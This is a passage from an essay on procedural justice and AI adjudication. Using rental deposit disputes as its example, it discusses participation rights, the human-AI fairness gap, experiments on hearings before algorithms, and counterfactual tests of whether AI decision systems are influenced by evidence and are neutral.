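3. Forcing people to comply is just only if they could reasonably accept the procedure as a source of authority, even when it got their own case wrong.
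4. People who had no chance to observe, present evidence, argue and learn the reasons cannot reasonably accept it. They can always object that the tribunal never considered part of their case.
5. A final and binding judgment therefore requires a right to participate, whatever participation does for accuracy.

Parties have a right only to the chance to present their evidence. A tenant who could have sent photographs of the kitchen but didn't bother has no grounds to complain that the court didn't consider them.

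The argument depends mostly on its claim about what people can reasonably accept. A tenant might accept a procedure with no hearing because it makes fewer mistakes than any other. Solum replies in a footnote that the procedure might be accurate on average but poor at the tenant's kind of case, and that the tenant might never have agreed to a procedure on grounds of accuracy alone. The first reply is still about accuracy, and the second assumes the refusal that the argument was supposed to justify. The claim needs an account of what a losing party may reasonably demand that doesn't already assume a hearing.

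One argument for giving people a hearing is an analogy with legislation. Most people would call a benevolent dictator's laws illegitimate even if the laws were excellent and the citizens would have voted for them. Robert Bone, a scholar of civil procedure, objected that a legislature can set the driving age without giving each teenager a hearing. Solum answers that people participate by voting when the state makes rules for everyone, and through a hearing when it applies those rules to one person. Readers who think the dictator's laws are illegitimate have some reason to say the same of a court that hears nobody, though someone who consistently puts outcomes first can reject the analogy at the start.

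### An oracle that is never wrong

Solum separates the value of a hearing from its effect on accuracy by imagining a perfectly accurate criminal court that sits in secret and excludes the defendant. He calls it Star Chamber, after the old English tribunal. Anyone it convicts knows they are guilty, so they cannot complain that it is unreliable. Solum still finds the court unfair, and he thinks many other people will too.

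He also considers restoring parts of the hearing. He finds letting defendants watch in silence in some ways more horrifying than keeping them outside. Letting them submit a statement without knowing anything else about the proceedings would, he thinks, be a slight or perhaps substantial improvement, but still unfair. This is uncomfortably close to a website where people can upload material but can't see what the other side has uploaded.

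For deposits, the equivalent is an oracle that takes the names of the landlord and tenant and always correctly states who should get the $1,200. Solum's argument from legitimacy is weakest here because it concerns how people bound by a mistaken decision could accept it. The oracle makes no mistakes, so the tenant cannot object that it overlooked a relevant fact.

A second difficulty comes from Solum's account of what makes a hearing meaningful. The economist Louis Kaplow had asked whether anyone would value a hearing they knew could not affect the decision. Solum replied that this wouldn't be a real hearing, any more than a wheel that turns nothing is part of a machine. But a hearing added to the oracle would either leave the decision unchanged or replace a right answer with a wrong one. So either no modification could make the oracle legitimate, or a hearing is not always a condition of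 legitimacy. Someone who shares Solum's reaction to Star Chamber can accept the first conclusion. But that reaction may be unreliable, because nobody has dealt with an infallible court, and people asked to imagine one may still distrust it without noticing.

The oracle's perfect accuracy about existing law still does not give people a way to object to that law. A landlord may think the rule on ordinary wear is unjust and want to say so where it is enforced, without expecting to win. Solum counts this kind of dissent among the reasons for participation.

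The oracle also depends on a right answer already existing. Legal rules are general and incomplete, and Solum thinks part of a court's job is to complete them. Suppose the carpet has faded along one edge, and neither the statute nor any earlier case settles whether that is ordinary wear. Whoever decides the dispute is then making a small piece of law for this landlord and tenant, so the analogy with legislation applies much more directly. This is probably the best objection to the oracle. It is strongest when competent lawyers disagree, and very weak when the only question is whether the tenant burned the counter.

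Another of Solum's thought experiments is more useful for real systems, which make mistakes. A creditor sues a competent adult, but the court refuses to let the defendant take part and appoints a guardian to run the defence. The guardian makes good decisions and the proceeding is no less accurate than usual, but the defendant loses and knows the court has made a mistake. The defendant has a serious objection: "I would have argued it differently." People could make the same objection to a platform that assembled both sides' cases from its own records and let neither side add anything.

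### The people who never get a hearing

The strongest argument for the outcome-first view is that delay, expense and wrong decisions are also unfair to people, and that many of those people don't get a hearing now. Someone can accept this argument and still value hearings.

In an invented example, 1,000 tenants each have a sound claim to a $1,200 deposit. A court offers each of them a proper hearing, but attending costs $150 and takes a day off work, so 600 give up. The court decides 90 per cent of the remaining 400 cases correctly, and 360 tenants get their money. If a free automatic system decided claims with the same accuracy but without hearings, all 1,000 would use it and 900 would get their money. The numbers are made up, but the burden of attending a hearing does commonly deter people with sound claims. Anyone who prefers the court has to explain why other people's hearings mattered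 more than the deposits of 540 tenants, most of whom wouldn't have had a hearing either.

Solum accepts much of this. He thinks a correct award can be unjust if the winner's legal fees exceed it, and that a system with perfect accuracy would be monstrous if each case took up the parties' whole lives. He also quotes the judge Henry Friendly, who warned that deserving claimants would probably end up paying for the protection of undeserving ones.

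The outcome-first argument for abolishing hearings also requires the premise that a denied hearing and a lost deposit can be measured on the same scale. David Rosenberg, writing about mass injury claims, supplied that premise by treating the wish for an individual hearing as a "subjective taste" that people could indulge if they paid the full cost. Kaplow added evidence that the taste is weak: winners seldom complain that they didn't get their day in court, most civil cases settle, and private disability insurance presumably doesn't provide for formal hearings.

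The evidence is relevant to what people want, but people can have a right and choose not to use it. Solum compares Rosenberg's premise to treating free speech as a taste for making noise, a description from which the conclusion follows automatically. He also argues that settlement usually involves participation, because people negotiate for themselves or through a lawyer. That is a fair reply about cases like New Jersey's car accident claims, most of which used to settle privately, but it doesn't apply to a tenant who drops a claim because filing it isn't worth the trouble.

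Solum rejects the single scale. He puts participation and accuracy in what philosophers call lexical order, so a procedure's accuracy counts only once it satisfies the right to participate. Ahn proposes a similar rule for AI systems, which would exclude any use that fails minimum rights and compare the rest on performance. A strict lexical order implies that the court in the deposit example is better no matter how many tenants give up on it, which is hard to believe.

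The conflict is smaller in practice because Solum's right applies only to final and binding decisions, and an adequate representative can stand in where a hearing is impracticable. The automatic system could decide all 1,000 claims within minutes and let either side demand a hearing before the decision became final. The 100 tenants it wrongly refused would then have a remedy, and the 900 it got right would usually have their money sooner, though some would have to go through a hearing if the other side demanded one. This arrangement works only if demanding a hearing is cheap and easy. If it takes $150 and a day's work, many of those 100 tenants will give up, just as they would have given up on going to court.

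### When being heard keeps people quiet

If fair treatment makes people accept bad results, someone who intends to produce bad results has a reason to treat people nicely. MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword for this reason, and thinks researchers have neglected the danger. Across 45 studies that Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed in 1996, the fairness of the process typically mattered more to people who had done badly, who are also the people most likely to have grounds for complaint.

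One of MacCoun's collaborators saw a judge use this at a settlement conference in an injury case. The lawyers had agreed on terms without their clients present, but the plaintiff's lawyer worried that the client would refuse because she wanted a hearing. So the judge put on a robe and staged one in an otherwise empty courtroom, where she told her story from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement. Another time, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

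Critics have called the general problem "false consciousness", the Marxist idea that institutions keep people from seeing how the system works against them. Ronald Cohen argued in 1985 that employers, whose interests conflict with their workers', may offer workers a limited say to win their loyalty. In "Let Them Eat Due Process", Craig Haney argued that the American preoccupation with procedure draws attention away from large social inequalities. In 1952, the sociologist Erving Goffman described a similar practice among confidence tricksters. After the victim, or "mark", has lost his money, an accomplice stays behind to console him so that he accepts the loss quietly. Goffman thought the complaint departments of shops served much the same purpose.

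In a laboratory experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, even students who spoke after the target was fixed felt more in control than those who never spoke. The researchers warned that this effect would be even more likely if a decision-maker hid how little the input mattered. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, report that having a voice makes people think they will get what they want.

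Defenders of the research can point to Tyler's statement that his work describes what makes people defer to authorities and takes no position on whether they should. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a platform with high ratings. Defenders can also point out that the researchers raised the danger themselves. Tyler and Kathleen McGraw argued in a 1986 article that Americans learn to focus on opportunities to speak rather than on actual control over decisions.

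The findings don't fit the view that fair treatment pacifies the oppressed. Many of the most reliable ones come from civil disputes between ordinary people, where the outcome is little evidence of whether society is just. Fair treatment doesn't seem to affect members of ethnic minorities more than other people, and it has less effect on those who identify weakly with the wider society. Telling litigants that they are wrong to value courtesy is also somewhat condescending. People who adjust to losses they cannot change are often psychologically healthier for it.

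The charge of condescension applies to critics who claim to know what litigants should want. But the tenant with the warm letter falsely believes that the system considered the photographs, and a critic can show this without a theory of the tenant's real interests. MacCoun proposes studying the problem this way, by comparing what people conclude from a procedure with how the decision was made. If tenants who submit a statement expect to win 70 per cent of the time but win only 20 per cent, a researcher can report the mismatch without deciding how often they should win.

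The woman in the witness chair is a harder case. She kept control of the decision, since she could still have refused to settle, and someone did listen to her. If she thought her testimony could affect the terms, the judge misled her. If she knew the terms were fixed and wanted to tell a judge what had happened to her anyway, it is hard to say what she lost.

The same research also suggests a partial protection. Lind and Kees van den Bos think people use the fairness of a process as a substitute for information they lack, such as whether the authority is trustworthy or how others have fared. In their experiments, having a voice made less difference to people who already knew what others had received. If a platform published how often tenants win, and how much, polite letters might therefore earn it less goodwill. This is a hopeful guess, because the experiments took place in laboratories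 and the effect of having a voice rarely disappeared.

### A human signature on a machine's decision

Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that people rate machine judges as less fair than human ones, a difference they named the human-AI fairness gap. An obvious remedy is to have a human judge review the machine's recommendation, which gives AI adjudicators a new way to appear fair.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this in two experiments with a combined sample of 7,651. Participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. According to a seminar abstract for an earlier version of the study (Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics, ACLE, 2025), the researchers randomly assigned participants to a robot,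 human or hybrid court. In the courts with a human judge, they also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief.

Adding human review eliminated the gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals, who still rated the hybrid procedure as less fair than a purely human one. The earlier version, based on more than 4,800 observations, found that the gap between robot and human courts was significantly smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Both findings can be true, because a group can start with a smaller gap and have less of it closed.

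This may be because Black liberals have less faith in human judges, so adding one reassures them less. However, MacCoun cites American survey data from 2003 in which racial and ethnic groups held similar views of the courts and differed mainly over the police.

Chen and colleagues warn that their result creates a risk of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of every 1,000 arbitration awards wrong. A reviewer who skims each draft for a minute catches 5 of the errors, leaving 95 wrong awards, while one who rereads the whole file catches 60, leaving 40. If the public rates both schemes as highly as a human arbitrator, a provider that cares about ratings has no reason to pay for the careful reviewer. The provider might not have to hide how brief the review is, since the study's participants were assessing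 courts that differed in how thoroughly the judge reviewed.

The participants may reasonably have wanted someone to be answerable for the decision, and even a hasty judge is answerable in a way that a program is not. A person with the final say can also refuse to sign an outrageous draft. However, the experiments asked people to evaluate decisions about others, and a party who later learns that the arbitrator spent a minute on their case may feel differently.

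On this evidence, people would rate the AAA-ICDR's scheme about as highly if the human arbitrator who issues each award only skimmed the draft. Counting how often the arbitrator changes a draft would help only a little in judging how careful the review is, because few changes could mean either good drafts or an inattentive reviewer. A provider could tell these apart by including some test drafts with known errors and counting how many the arbitrator catches.

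## Voice: can a machine give someone a hearing?

In a court hearing, a tenant can usually speak, be understood by the judge and affect the decision. An AI system may provide one of these without the others. For example, a website may accept the tenant's photographs but never pass them to the program that decides the case. An evaluation of voice therefore has to assess each of the three separately.

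A machine can give people the chance to speak. It can take a tenant's statement at midnight, at almost any length, so the tenant needn't miss a day's work. But what the tenant says still depends on the design of the form. In *e-Nudging Justice*, Sela (2019) argues that in online courts built for people without lawyers, details such as check boxes, drop-down menus and text boxes steer what people enter, usually without their noticing. People are easiest to steer when a decision is rare and difficult and they get little prompt feedback, and filing a lawsuit generally fits that description. If a deposit form offers only "damage", "cleaning" and "unpaid rent", a tenant who thinks the landlord's photographs show a different apartment has nowhere to say so. A chatbot could ask open questions instead, but those would steer the tenant too.

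Whether a machine can understand anyone is disputed. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen and colleagues describe the usual doubt, that machines "hear without comprehending". They trace it to the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that a machine could produce perfect Chinese sentences without knowing what they meant. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, in which inserting ungrammatical distractions into a passage cut the accuracy of some reading programs from over 75 per cent to 7 per cent. Current models read far better, but that doesn't answer Searle, because he assumed that the machine performs perfectly.

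When evaluating a system that settles deposit claims, an evaluator can set aside much of the debate over whether a machine can give someone a hearing. The evaluator can check whether the system connects the tenant's photograph of the floor with the landlord's claim about it and can restate the tenant's point accurately. These checks don't show whether anyone is there to appreciate the tenant's point of view, which matters to someone who, like Waldron, thinks courts give people a hearing out of respect for their dignity.

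A machine can also let the tenant's words affect the decision, though it may not do so. This would give the tenant influence over the decision but not control of it. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, propose giving people control over the outcome of algorithmic mediation, along with more transparency about it. Outcome control is a form of decision control, so it goes beyond voice.

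### A hearing before an algorithm

Chen and colleagues tested whether the public sees any value in a hearing before a machine. In September 2020, they gave each of 1,710 Americans one of three stories about a man named John Smith. In the first, John seeks a refund in arbitration for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In the second, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he is awaiting sentence for manslaughter because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack while John was robbing the bank. John loses in every story, getting no refund, no bail or the maximum sentence.

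The researchers randomly varied three other details, making 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions. The decider was a human or an algorithm, and in both cases participants read that the decider was very good at the task. John either had a hearing or didn't. If the decider was an algorithm, the hearing meant talking to a computer that transcribed his speech, and the algorithm could also assess his credibility and emotions. The decision was either "interpretable", meaning that anyone could follow it through a flowchart and see how a different fact would have changed it, or too complex to describe in simple terms. Interpretability in this sense differs from giving reasons, since a judge can write reasons that don't reveal how much each factor counted.

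Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021, the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story, to have enough participants to detect a difference between hearings before humans and before algorithms. The last two rows of the table are sums of coefficients from their regressions.

| Change to the procedure | Study 1 (three stories) | Study 2 (bail only) |
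|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.305 | +0.295 |
| A hearing, when a human decides | +0.471 | +0.355 |
| A hearing, when an algorithm decides | +0.134 | +0.226 |

A hearing evidently means something to people even when a machine gives it. In the larger study, a hearing made the algorithm's procedure seem clearly fairer, though in the smaller one the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Chen and colleagues also conclude that a hearing adds no more to the perceived fairness of a human decision-maker's procedure than to that of an algorithm's, because the difference was not statistically significant in either study.

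That conclusion is too strong, because the hearing helped the human more than the machine both times. The average difference, weighted by precision, is about 0.17 points (95 per cent confidence interval: roughly zero to 0.35). People probably value a hearing before a machine, but somewhat less than one before a person.

### Algorithmic offsetting

If a hearing makes an algorithm seem fairer, a court could offer hearings to compensate for the human-AI fairness gap. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", which means giving people protections with a machine judge that they wouldn't have had with a human one. In the larger study, using an algorithm instead of a human lowered perceived fairness by 0.578 points, while a hearing and an interpretable decision together raised it by 0.582 (0.287 + 0.295). The researchers found no significant difference in perceived fairness between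 an algorithm that offered both protections and a human who offered neither.

The human in that comparison is a low standard to meet. When both deciders held a hearing, the human scored about 0.65 points higher in the larger study. Offsetting is therefore most relevant where the human process is already limited, as in the AAA-ICDR's construction cases, which are decided on documents alone whoever drafts the award. A machine that could question both builders about the documents might seem at least as fair as an arbitrator who only read them. It offers much less to a tenant who would otherwise get half an hour with a patient judge, unless the tenant would have given up before reaching the judge, as in the earlier example.

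Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could misuse the idea by holding extensive hearings that never change a result, or by giving soothing but false explanations. Their experiments couldn't detect this, because participants knew only what they read about the hearing in a story. Research on human decision-makers suggests that such deception works best when people don't notice it. Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones found in 2002 that when people had little chance of influencing a decision, speaking up made the procedure seem less fair.

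### Why accuracy explained more than voice

The researchers also asked why the algorithm seemed less fair. Participants had estimated how often the decider was correct and rated whether it considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel that he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments. Mediation analysis, a statistical technique, estimates how much of an effect passes through each of these beliefs. If perceived accuracy explained the whole difference in fairness, people who thought the human and the algorithm equally accurate would also rate them equally fair.

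In the larger study, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3 per cent. Understanding accounted for 12.0 per cent and voice for only 2.0 per cent. Chen and colleagues infer that people object mainly to "hard" shortcomings that better technology could fix, and that proof of a machine's superior accuracy might eventually close or reverse the gap.

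The study's design makes the 2 per cent figure for voice less surprising. The stories gave John the same opportunity to speak whether a human or an algorithm decided his case, so participants had little reason to think he'd have more of it before a human. The question about voice also covered only this opportunity. Voice in the fuller sense includes having one's case considered, which the researchers counted under thoroughness. Someone who thinks the algorithm overlooked relevant facts may well be complaining that it didn't listen to John. If beliefs about understanding and thoroughness count as part of voice, then voice accounts for much more than 2 per cent of the gap, although the separate percentages can't simply be added up.

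The analysis also assumes that nothing influences both the fairness ratings and the beliefs that supposedly explain them, apart from the type of decider and the characteristics the researchers adjusted for, such as trust in legal authorities. This is a strong assumption, and the researchers say they cannot verify it. For example, a participant who dislikes algorithms might rate one lower on every question. Participants also thought the algorithm less accurate even though the story described it as highly accurate, so publishing a good error rate might not persuade everyone.

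### What observers can't tell us

The camera dispute is the story most like a deposit claim, and readers rated its procedure lowest whether a human or an algorithm decided. The average was about 3.6 for a human and 3.2 for an algorithm, compared with 4.6 and 4.2 in the bail story. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Alternatively, readers may have thought John was right about the camera. He had sent the retailer photographs, much as the tenant did. Skitka's work suggests that people who are sure the result is wrong give a good procedure little credit.

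The stories may have made a hearing look more valuable than it is. In the versions without one, participants read that there was sometimes a hearing but not in John's case, which might suggest that someone had singled him out. But about one participant in five couldn't correctly recall whether John had a hearing, and their ratings would make the measured effect of a hearing smaller.

The machine's hearing was also poor by current standards. A computer transcribed what John said, but the story didn't describe the algorithm asking questions or replying. A language model can tell the tenant that the photographs don't show the kitchen and ask for one that does. This might make a hearing before a machine seem more worthwhile than it did in 2021, and researchers could test that with experiments that describe such an exchange.

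The larger limitation is that everyone in these studies was reading about somebody else's case. Observers can consider the procedure calmly because, unlike John, they have no money or freedom at stake. The prisoners in California did have a personal stake, and they talked mostly about results.

### People who were subject to the decision

*Can computers be fair?* (Sela, 2018) compared online mediation and arbitration run by software with the same procedures run by people, and measured how fairly the disputants themselves felt treated. Covering both procedures matters because disputants can walk away from a software mediator that misses the point, but not from a software arbitrator. The experiment is worth repeating with current language models, which can discuss the contents of a photograph in a way that software in 2018 could not.

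Economists ran a simpler experiment with real money. In each round, four players received 200 points each and chose how many to put into a shared project. Every point contributed paid all four players half a point, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned the most by keeping their own points. Anyone who kept some had to be punished, and could choose whether a computer or a fifth player acting as judge would set the penalty. At the end, the players were paid in euros for one random round.

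The researchers varied how much freedom the punisher had. In the first version, the computer and the human judge applied the same fixed table, so a player who contributed 100 points lost 95 more under either. In the second, a player who contributed 100 points lost 95 more under a mild table or 150 more under a harsh one. The computer picked the table at random, while the human judge chose it. In the third, players knew only that they would lose some points.

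Players who had broken the rule badly tended to prefer the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be. They may have expected a human to be angry with them. Players rated the computer's penalties and the human's about equally fair, with one exception. When a human judge could have been harsh and chose the mild penalty, players thought it fairer than the identical penalty from the computer (p = 0.0002).

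The experiment is weak evidence that the human-AI fairness gap disappears once people have something to lose. Players chose who would punish them, so those who rated the computer were mostly people willing to use it. They were also asked whether the punishment was fair, which is a question about the outcome. And nobody had a hearing, because players couldn't explain a low contribution to either punisher.

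The exception for mild penalties is more informative about voice. The human judge got credit for mercy, which requires that the judge could have chosen otherwise. In court, people often speak to ask for mercy as well as to supply facts, as John does when he asks for a lighter sentence because he never meant anyone to die. The computer in the experiment only tossed a coin between two tables, but if the finding carries over, a machine that reduced a sentence after such a plea might get less gratitude than a judge who did the same. This matters less in the deposit dispute, where the tenant is asking for money that is legally owed.

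People subject to decisions don't always prefer a human, either. In a 2020 field experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, workers who got their lists of items to collect from a computer terminal thought the lists fairer than did workers who got theirs from a manager. Perhaps the workers suspected managers of favouritism. A landlord or tenant who suspects local judges of favouritism could also think a machine fairer.

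### Feeling heard by a machine

Psychologists have asked people more directly whether a machine's reply makes them feel heard, though mostly in studies of emotional support rather than disputes. *AI can help people feel heard* distinguished the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient believed wrote it. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than those written by humans. According to USC (2024), the university behind the research, the human writers were untrained, and recipients felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI.

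The better writing roughly made up for the AI label, which resembles algorithmic offsetting. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarizes the same experiment and reports that people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when everyone knew the true author. A judge or professional mediator should be a tougher comparison than an untrained writer, but, as that paper's title indicates, outside evaluators also found AI more compassionate than experts.

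Later studies have confirmed the effect of the label. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers labeled each one "human" or "AI" at random. Participants found the replies labeled "human" more empathetic, but this effect was weaker the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports the same pattern in a small experiment with 84 graduate students in clinical psychology.

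In the newest work, *The AI empathy paradox*, published in January 2026, Joshua Wenger and colleagues ran four studies that let participants choose between an empathetic response from a human and one from ChatGPT. Participants chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time, even though they rated the AI's responses as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. Since about two in five chose the AI, a dispute platform that offered both might find that many tenants were content with the AI, while a majority still wanted a person available.

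Involving a human doesn't always remove the effect of an AI label. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which 1,050 participants rated medical advice attributed to a human, to AI, or to a human working with AI. They rated the human's advice as more empathetic and more reliable than the AI's, both by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. They rated advice from a human working with AI no better than advice from AI alone. Yet in the court experiments that raised the worry about human-washing, even brief human review closed the fairness gap. The difference may be that the medical label described who wrote the advice, while in the court experiments a human made the final decision. If so, people may accept a machine's draft from a judge who takes responsibility for the decision and still feel that the person who wrote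 to them wasn't really listening.

These studies measure the effect of a reply. In emotional support, the reply is most of what the person came for, but in adjudication it can be completely separate from the decision, as the warm letter was. A platform could also raise its ratings by hiding that a machine wrote its letters, so ratings from users who don't know this are hard to interpret.

The way a platform collects ratings could also make them misleading. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people rated a computer more favorably when the computer asked for the rating than when a person asked. A tenant will probably rate a chatbot mediator too favorably if the chatbot asks for the rating.

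### Changing the tenant's evidence

An evaluator can test whether the tenant's evidence could affect the decision by changing the evidence and running the case again. This is difficult with a human judge, who will remember the case, but a program can start afresh every time.

Suppose the landlord keeps the whole $1,200, claiming $700 for damage to the living-room floor and $500 for a burn on the kitchen counter, and submits a repair invoice for each. The tenant submits a short letter and a photograph, dated the day of the move, that shows only light scuffs on the floor. On this evidence, the tenant should get $700 back. The evaluator then makes one change at a time to the tenant's submission.

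| Change to the tenant's submission | What the tenant should get |
|---|---|
| None | $700 |
| Remove the photograph of the floor | $0 |
| Add a photograph of an unburned counter with the same date | $1,200 |
| Rewrite the letter in clumsier English | $700 |
| Add a paragraph about how stressful the move was | $700 |
| Attach the photograph of the floor twice | $700 |
| Remove the date from the photograph | Arguable |

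Removing the floor photograph and adding one of the counter are material changes, because they affect what the tenant is owed. The clumsy English, the stressful move and the duplicate photograph are immaterial. Lawyers could disagree about the missing date, since the photograph might have been taken a year earlier, before any damage. Before running the test, an evaluator should have lawyers classify the changes and should set aside any the lawyers can't agree on. A language model may also give different answers to the same file, so the evaluator needs to run each version several times.

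The evaluator should report two rates. Let R be the share of material changes after which the award moves to the correct figure, and S the share of immaterial changes after which it stays the same. A system that ignores the tenant's submission has R = 0 and S = 1. It would still get half the cases right on a test with equal numbers of each kind of change, so overall accuracy would make it look better than it is. A system that changes its award whenever anything changes could get R = 1 and S = 0. One way to combine the rates is R + S − 1, which is 0 for both of these systems and 1 for a perfect one. With R = 0.8 and S = 0.9, the score is 0.7, although the separate rates are more useful to anyone trying to fix the system.

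Arguments are harder to test than photographs. Suppose the landlord's paperwork includes a move-in inventory that lists the burn on the counter. The tenant's letter points this out, and the system correctly awards $1,200. If the evaluator deletes that sentence from the letter and the award stays the same, the system may have ignored the letter, or it may have found the entry on its own. In the second case, the tenant has no grounds for complaint, except perhaps on Fuller's view.

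One solution is to start with cases that the system gets wrong when nobody points out the important fact. The evaluator collects, say, 50 files in which the system misses an entry like the one in the inventory, and adds a sentence from the tenant mentioning it. If the system then corrects 45 of the awards, the tenant's argument clearly has influence, but if it corrects only 5, speaking up will rarely help the tenant. This measures the practical value of a hearing quite directly, since it counts the mistakes a party could prevent by speaking.

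The same files can test for too much influence. The evaluator might add a confident statement that landlords may never deduct anything for kitchens. This is false in the example, so the award shouldn't change. A system that gives way to whoever writes most forcefully lets people affect the decision without considering what they say, and the landlord would be right to object.

Once parties learn what affects an award, they will also start to submit it. Chen and colleagues imagine a driver who paints a red car black because a robot judge gives heavier fines to flashier vehicles. Parties could similarly exploit a system that favours whoever submits more photographs, and the duplicate in the table is meant to detect that bias. It is harmless for parties to learn that dated photographs of each room help their case, because those are good evidence of the apartment's condition.

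A platform could do well on all of this and still deny people a hearing. The test covers only what reached the file, so it can't detect that a form had no place for the tenant's real complaint, or that the tenant never learned the landlord was alleging a burn. The AAA-ICDR lets parties correct the system's summary of their case, but this helps only with what they managed to submit. An evaluator could look for the earlier failures by giving volunteers the facts of a case, asking them to file a claim, and checking which facts are missing from the claim.

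A system also earns no credit on the test for considering an argument that should lose, such as a landlord's objection that the rule on ordinary wear is unjust. The correct award is the same whether or not the system considers the objection, so the only visible difference would be in the reply.

When a person reviews and signs the award, rerunning the program tests only the draft. The reviewer might correct a draft that ignored the tenant's photograph, or undo one that took proper account of it. To test the final award, the evaluator would have to send different versions of the file to reviewers at random, without telling them which cases were tests, and compare the awards they issue.

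## Neutrality: even-handedness that can be tested

A system could consider everything the tenant submits and still favour the landlord. Neutrality has three separate requirements. The decider should have no stake in the result, treat both parties equally during the case, and not let irrelevant facts affect the decision.

A decider can fail any one of these and still meet the other two. A judge who owns shares in the landlord's company might give both sides the same time and decide based only on the photographs. A judge with no shares might let the landlord answer the tenant's letter but never show the tenant that answer. Another might hear both sides equally and then believe the tenant because the tenant is a nurse.

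An evaluator can look for a stake in the outcome by finding out who pays the decider, and for unequal treatment by reading the case record. The influence of an irrelevant fact, such as a tenant's occupation, is harder to see, because nobody knows what a human judge would have decided if the tenant had a different job. If the decider is a program, the evaluator can find out by changing the occupation and rerunning the case.

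### Swapping one fact at a time

A test of neutrality uses only changes that shouldn't affect the award, such as the clumsier English in the test for voice. The evaluator might collect 200 deposit files that each depend on one yes-or-no question, such as whether the landlord must return the $1,200, and make a second version of each with one irrelevant fact changed, such as the tenant's name. Many should be close cases, since few systems will change their answer when one side has no evidence. The evaluator then counts how often the two versions produce different winners, and how often two runs of the same version do.

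If the evaluator swaps the tenant's letter for a clumsier version, that version must contain all the same facts. To test for bias towards people with lawyers, the evaluator should add a law firm's name to the landlord's letter but leave the arguments unchanged, because a better argument is relevant to the decision.

The same version of a model can often decide the same dispute differently from one run to the next. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites research by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models had to pick the winner of a legal dispute. Some models were inconsistent on up to half of the questions, even with temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero.

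For a single file, let p be the share of runs the tenant wins with the original version, and q the share after the swap. Then

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p),

baseline = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q),

flip rate − baseline = (p − q)².

The baseline is how often two runs of the same version disagree, averaged over the two versions. Suppose that, for all 200 files, the tenant wins 70 per cent of runs, but only 50 per cent once the landlord's letter carries a law firm's name. The flip rate is 50 per cent and the baseline is 46 per cent. The law firm's name has cut the tenant's chance of winning by 20 points, but the flip rate is only four points above the baseline, which looks harmless. The evaluator should therefore also report the change in the win rate.

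| Change to the file | Decisions that flip | Baseline | Change in tenants' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant's name suggests another ethnic group | 6% | 6% | None |
| The landlord's statement comes first | 18% | 6% | None |
| The tenant's letter is in clumsier English | 11% | 6% | −5 points |
| The landlord's letter carries a law firm's name | 14% | 6% | −8 points |

The name has no visible effect here. The order of the statements affects many cases but helps about as many tenants as it hurts, so the win rate alone wouldn't reveal the problem. The clumsy English and the letterhead both hurt tenants.

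A system can pass a neutrality test even if tenants and landlords win at different rates. If the law requires the landlord to prove the damage, tenants should win when neither side can prove anything.

### Sixty-five facts that shouldn't change a sentence

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on Chinese criminal cases. They altered one fact at a time in 1,100 court documents, drawing on a list of 65 characteristics, to produce 177,100 versions. Sixteen models then proposed sentences.

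The researchers divided the characteristics into two groups. "Substance" factors concern the crime and the people involved in it, such as the defendant's sex or the victim's age. "Procedure" factors concern the proceedings, such as the judge's age, the court's level, or whether the trial was broadcast online. A model that ignores the broadcast passes that part of the test, which doesn't measure whether the defendant got a fair hearing. The researchers also left out crimes for which a characteristic might be legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

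One of their three measures, "inconsistency", is the share of documents for which the sentence changes when the characteristic does, averaged over all the characteristics with more weight for those tested on more documents. With the temperature at zero, the average across 15 models was between 15 and 18 per cent (the paper gives both figures). Any change is included, so an extra month in prison counts as much as an extra decade. The formula also has no baseline for repeated runs, so some of the inconsistency may be ordinary variation.

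"Bias" means that the changes tend to go in one direction. The researchers estimated each characteristic's effect on the logarithm of the sentence, comparing each document only with altered versions of itself. They tested 96 values of the characteristics, such as "female" against "male". At a significance threshold of 10 per cent, about ten of these would look biased by chance. For 14 of the 15 models, the researchers found more than chance could plausibly explain.

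"Imbalanced inaccuracy" means that a model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. If men and women both got 150 months from the judges, a model that gave men 100 and women 200 would be biased but equally inaccurate for both. Fourteen of the 15 models failed on this measure too. The measure is based on taking the human judges' sentences as correct, which is a problem if those judges were biased. The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by an average of about 65 months.

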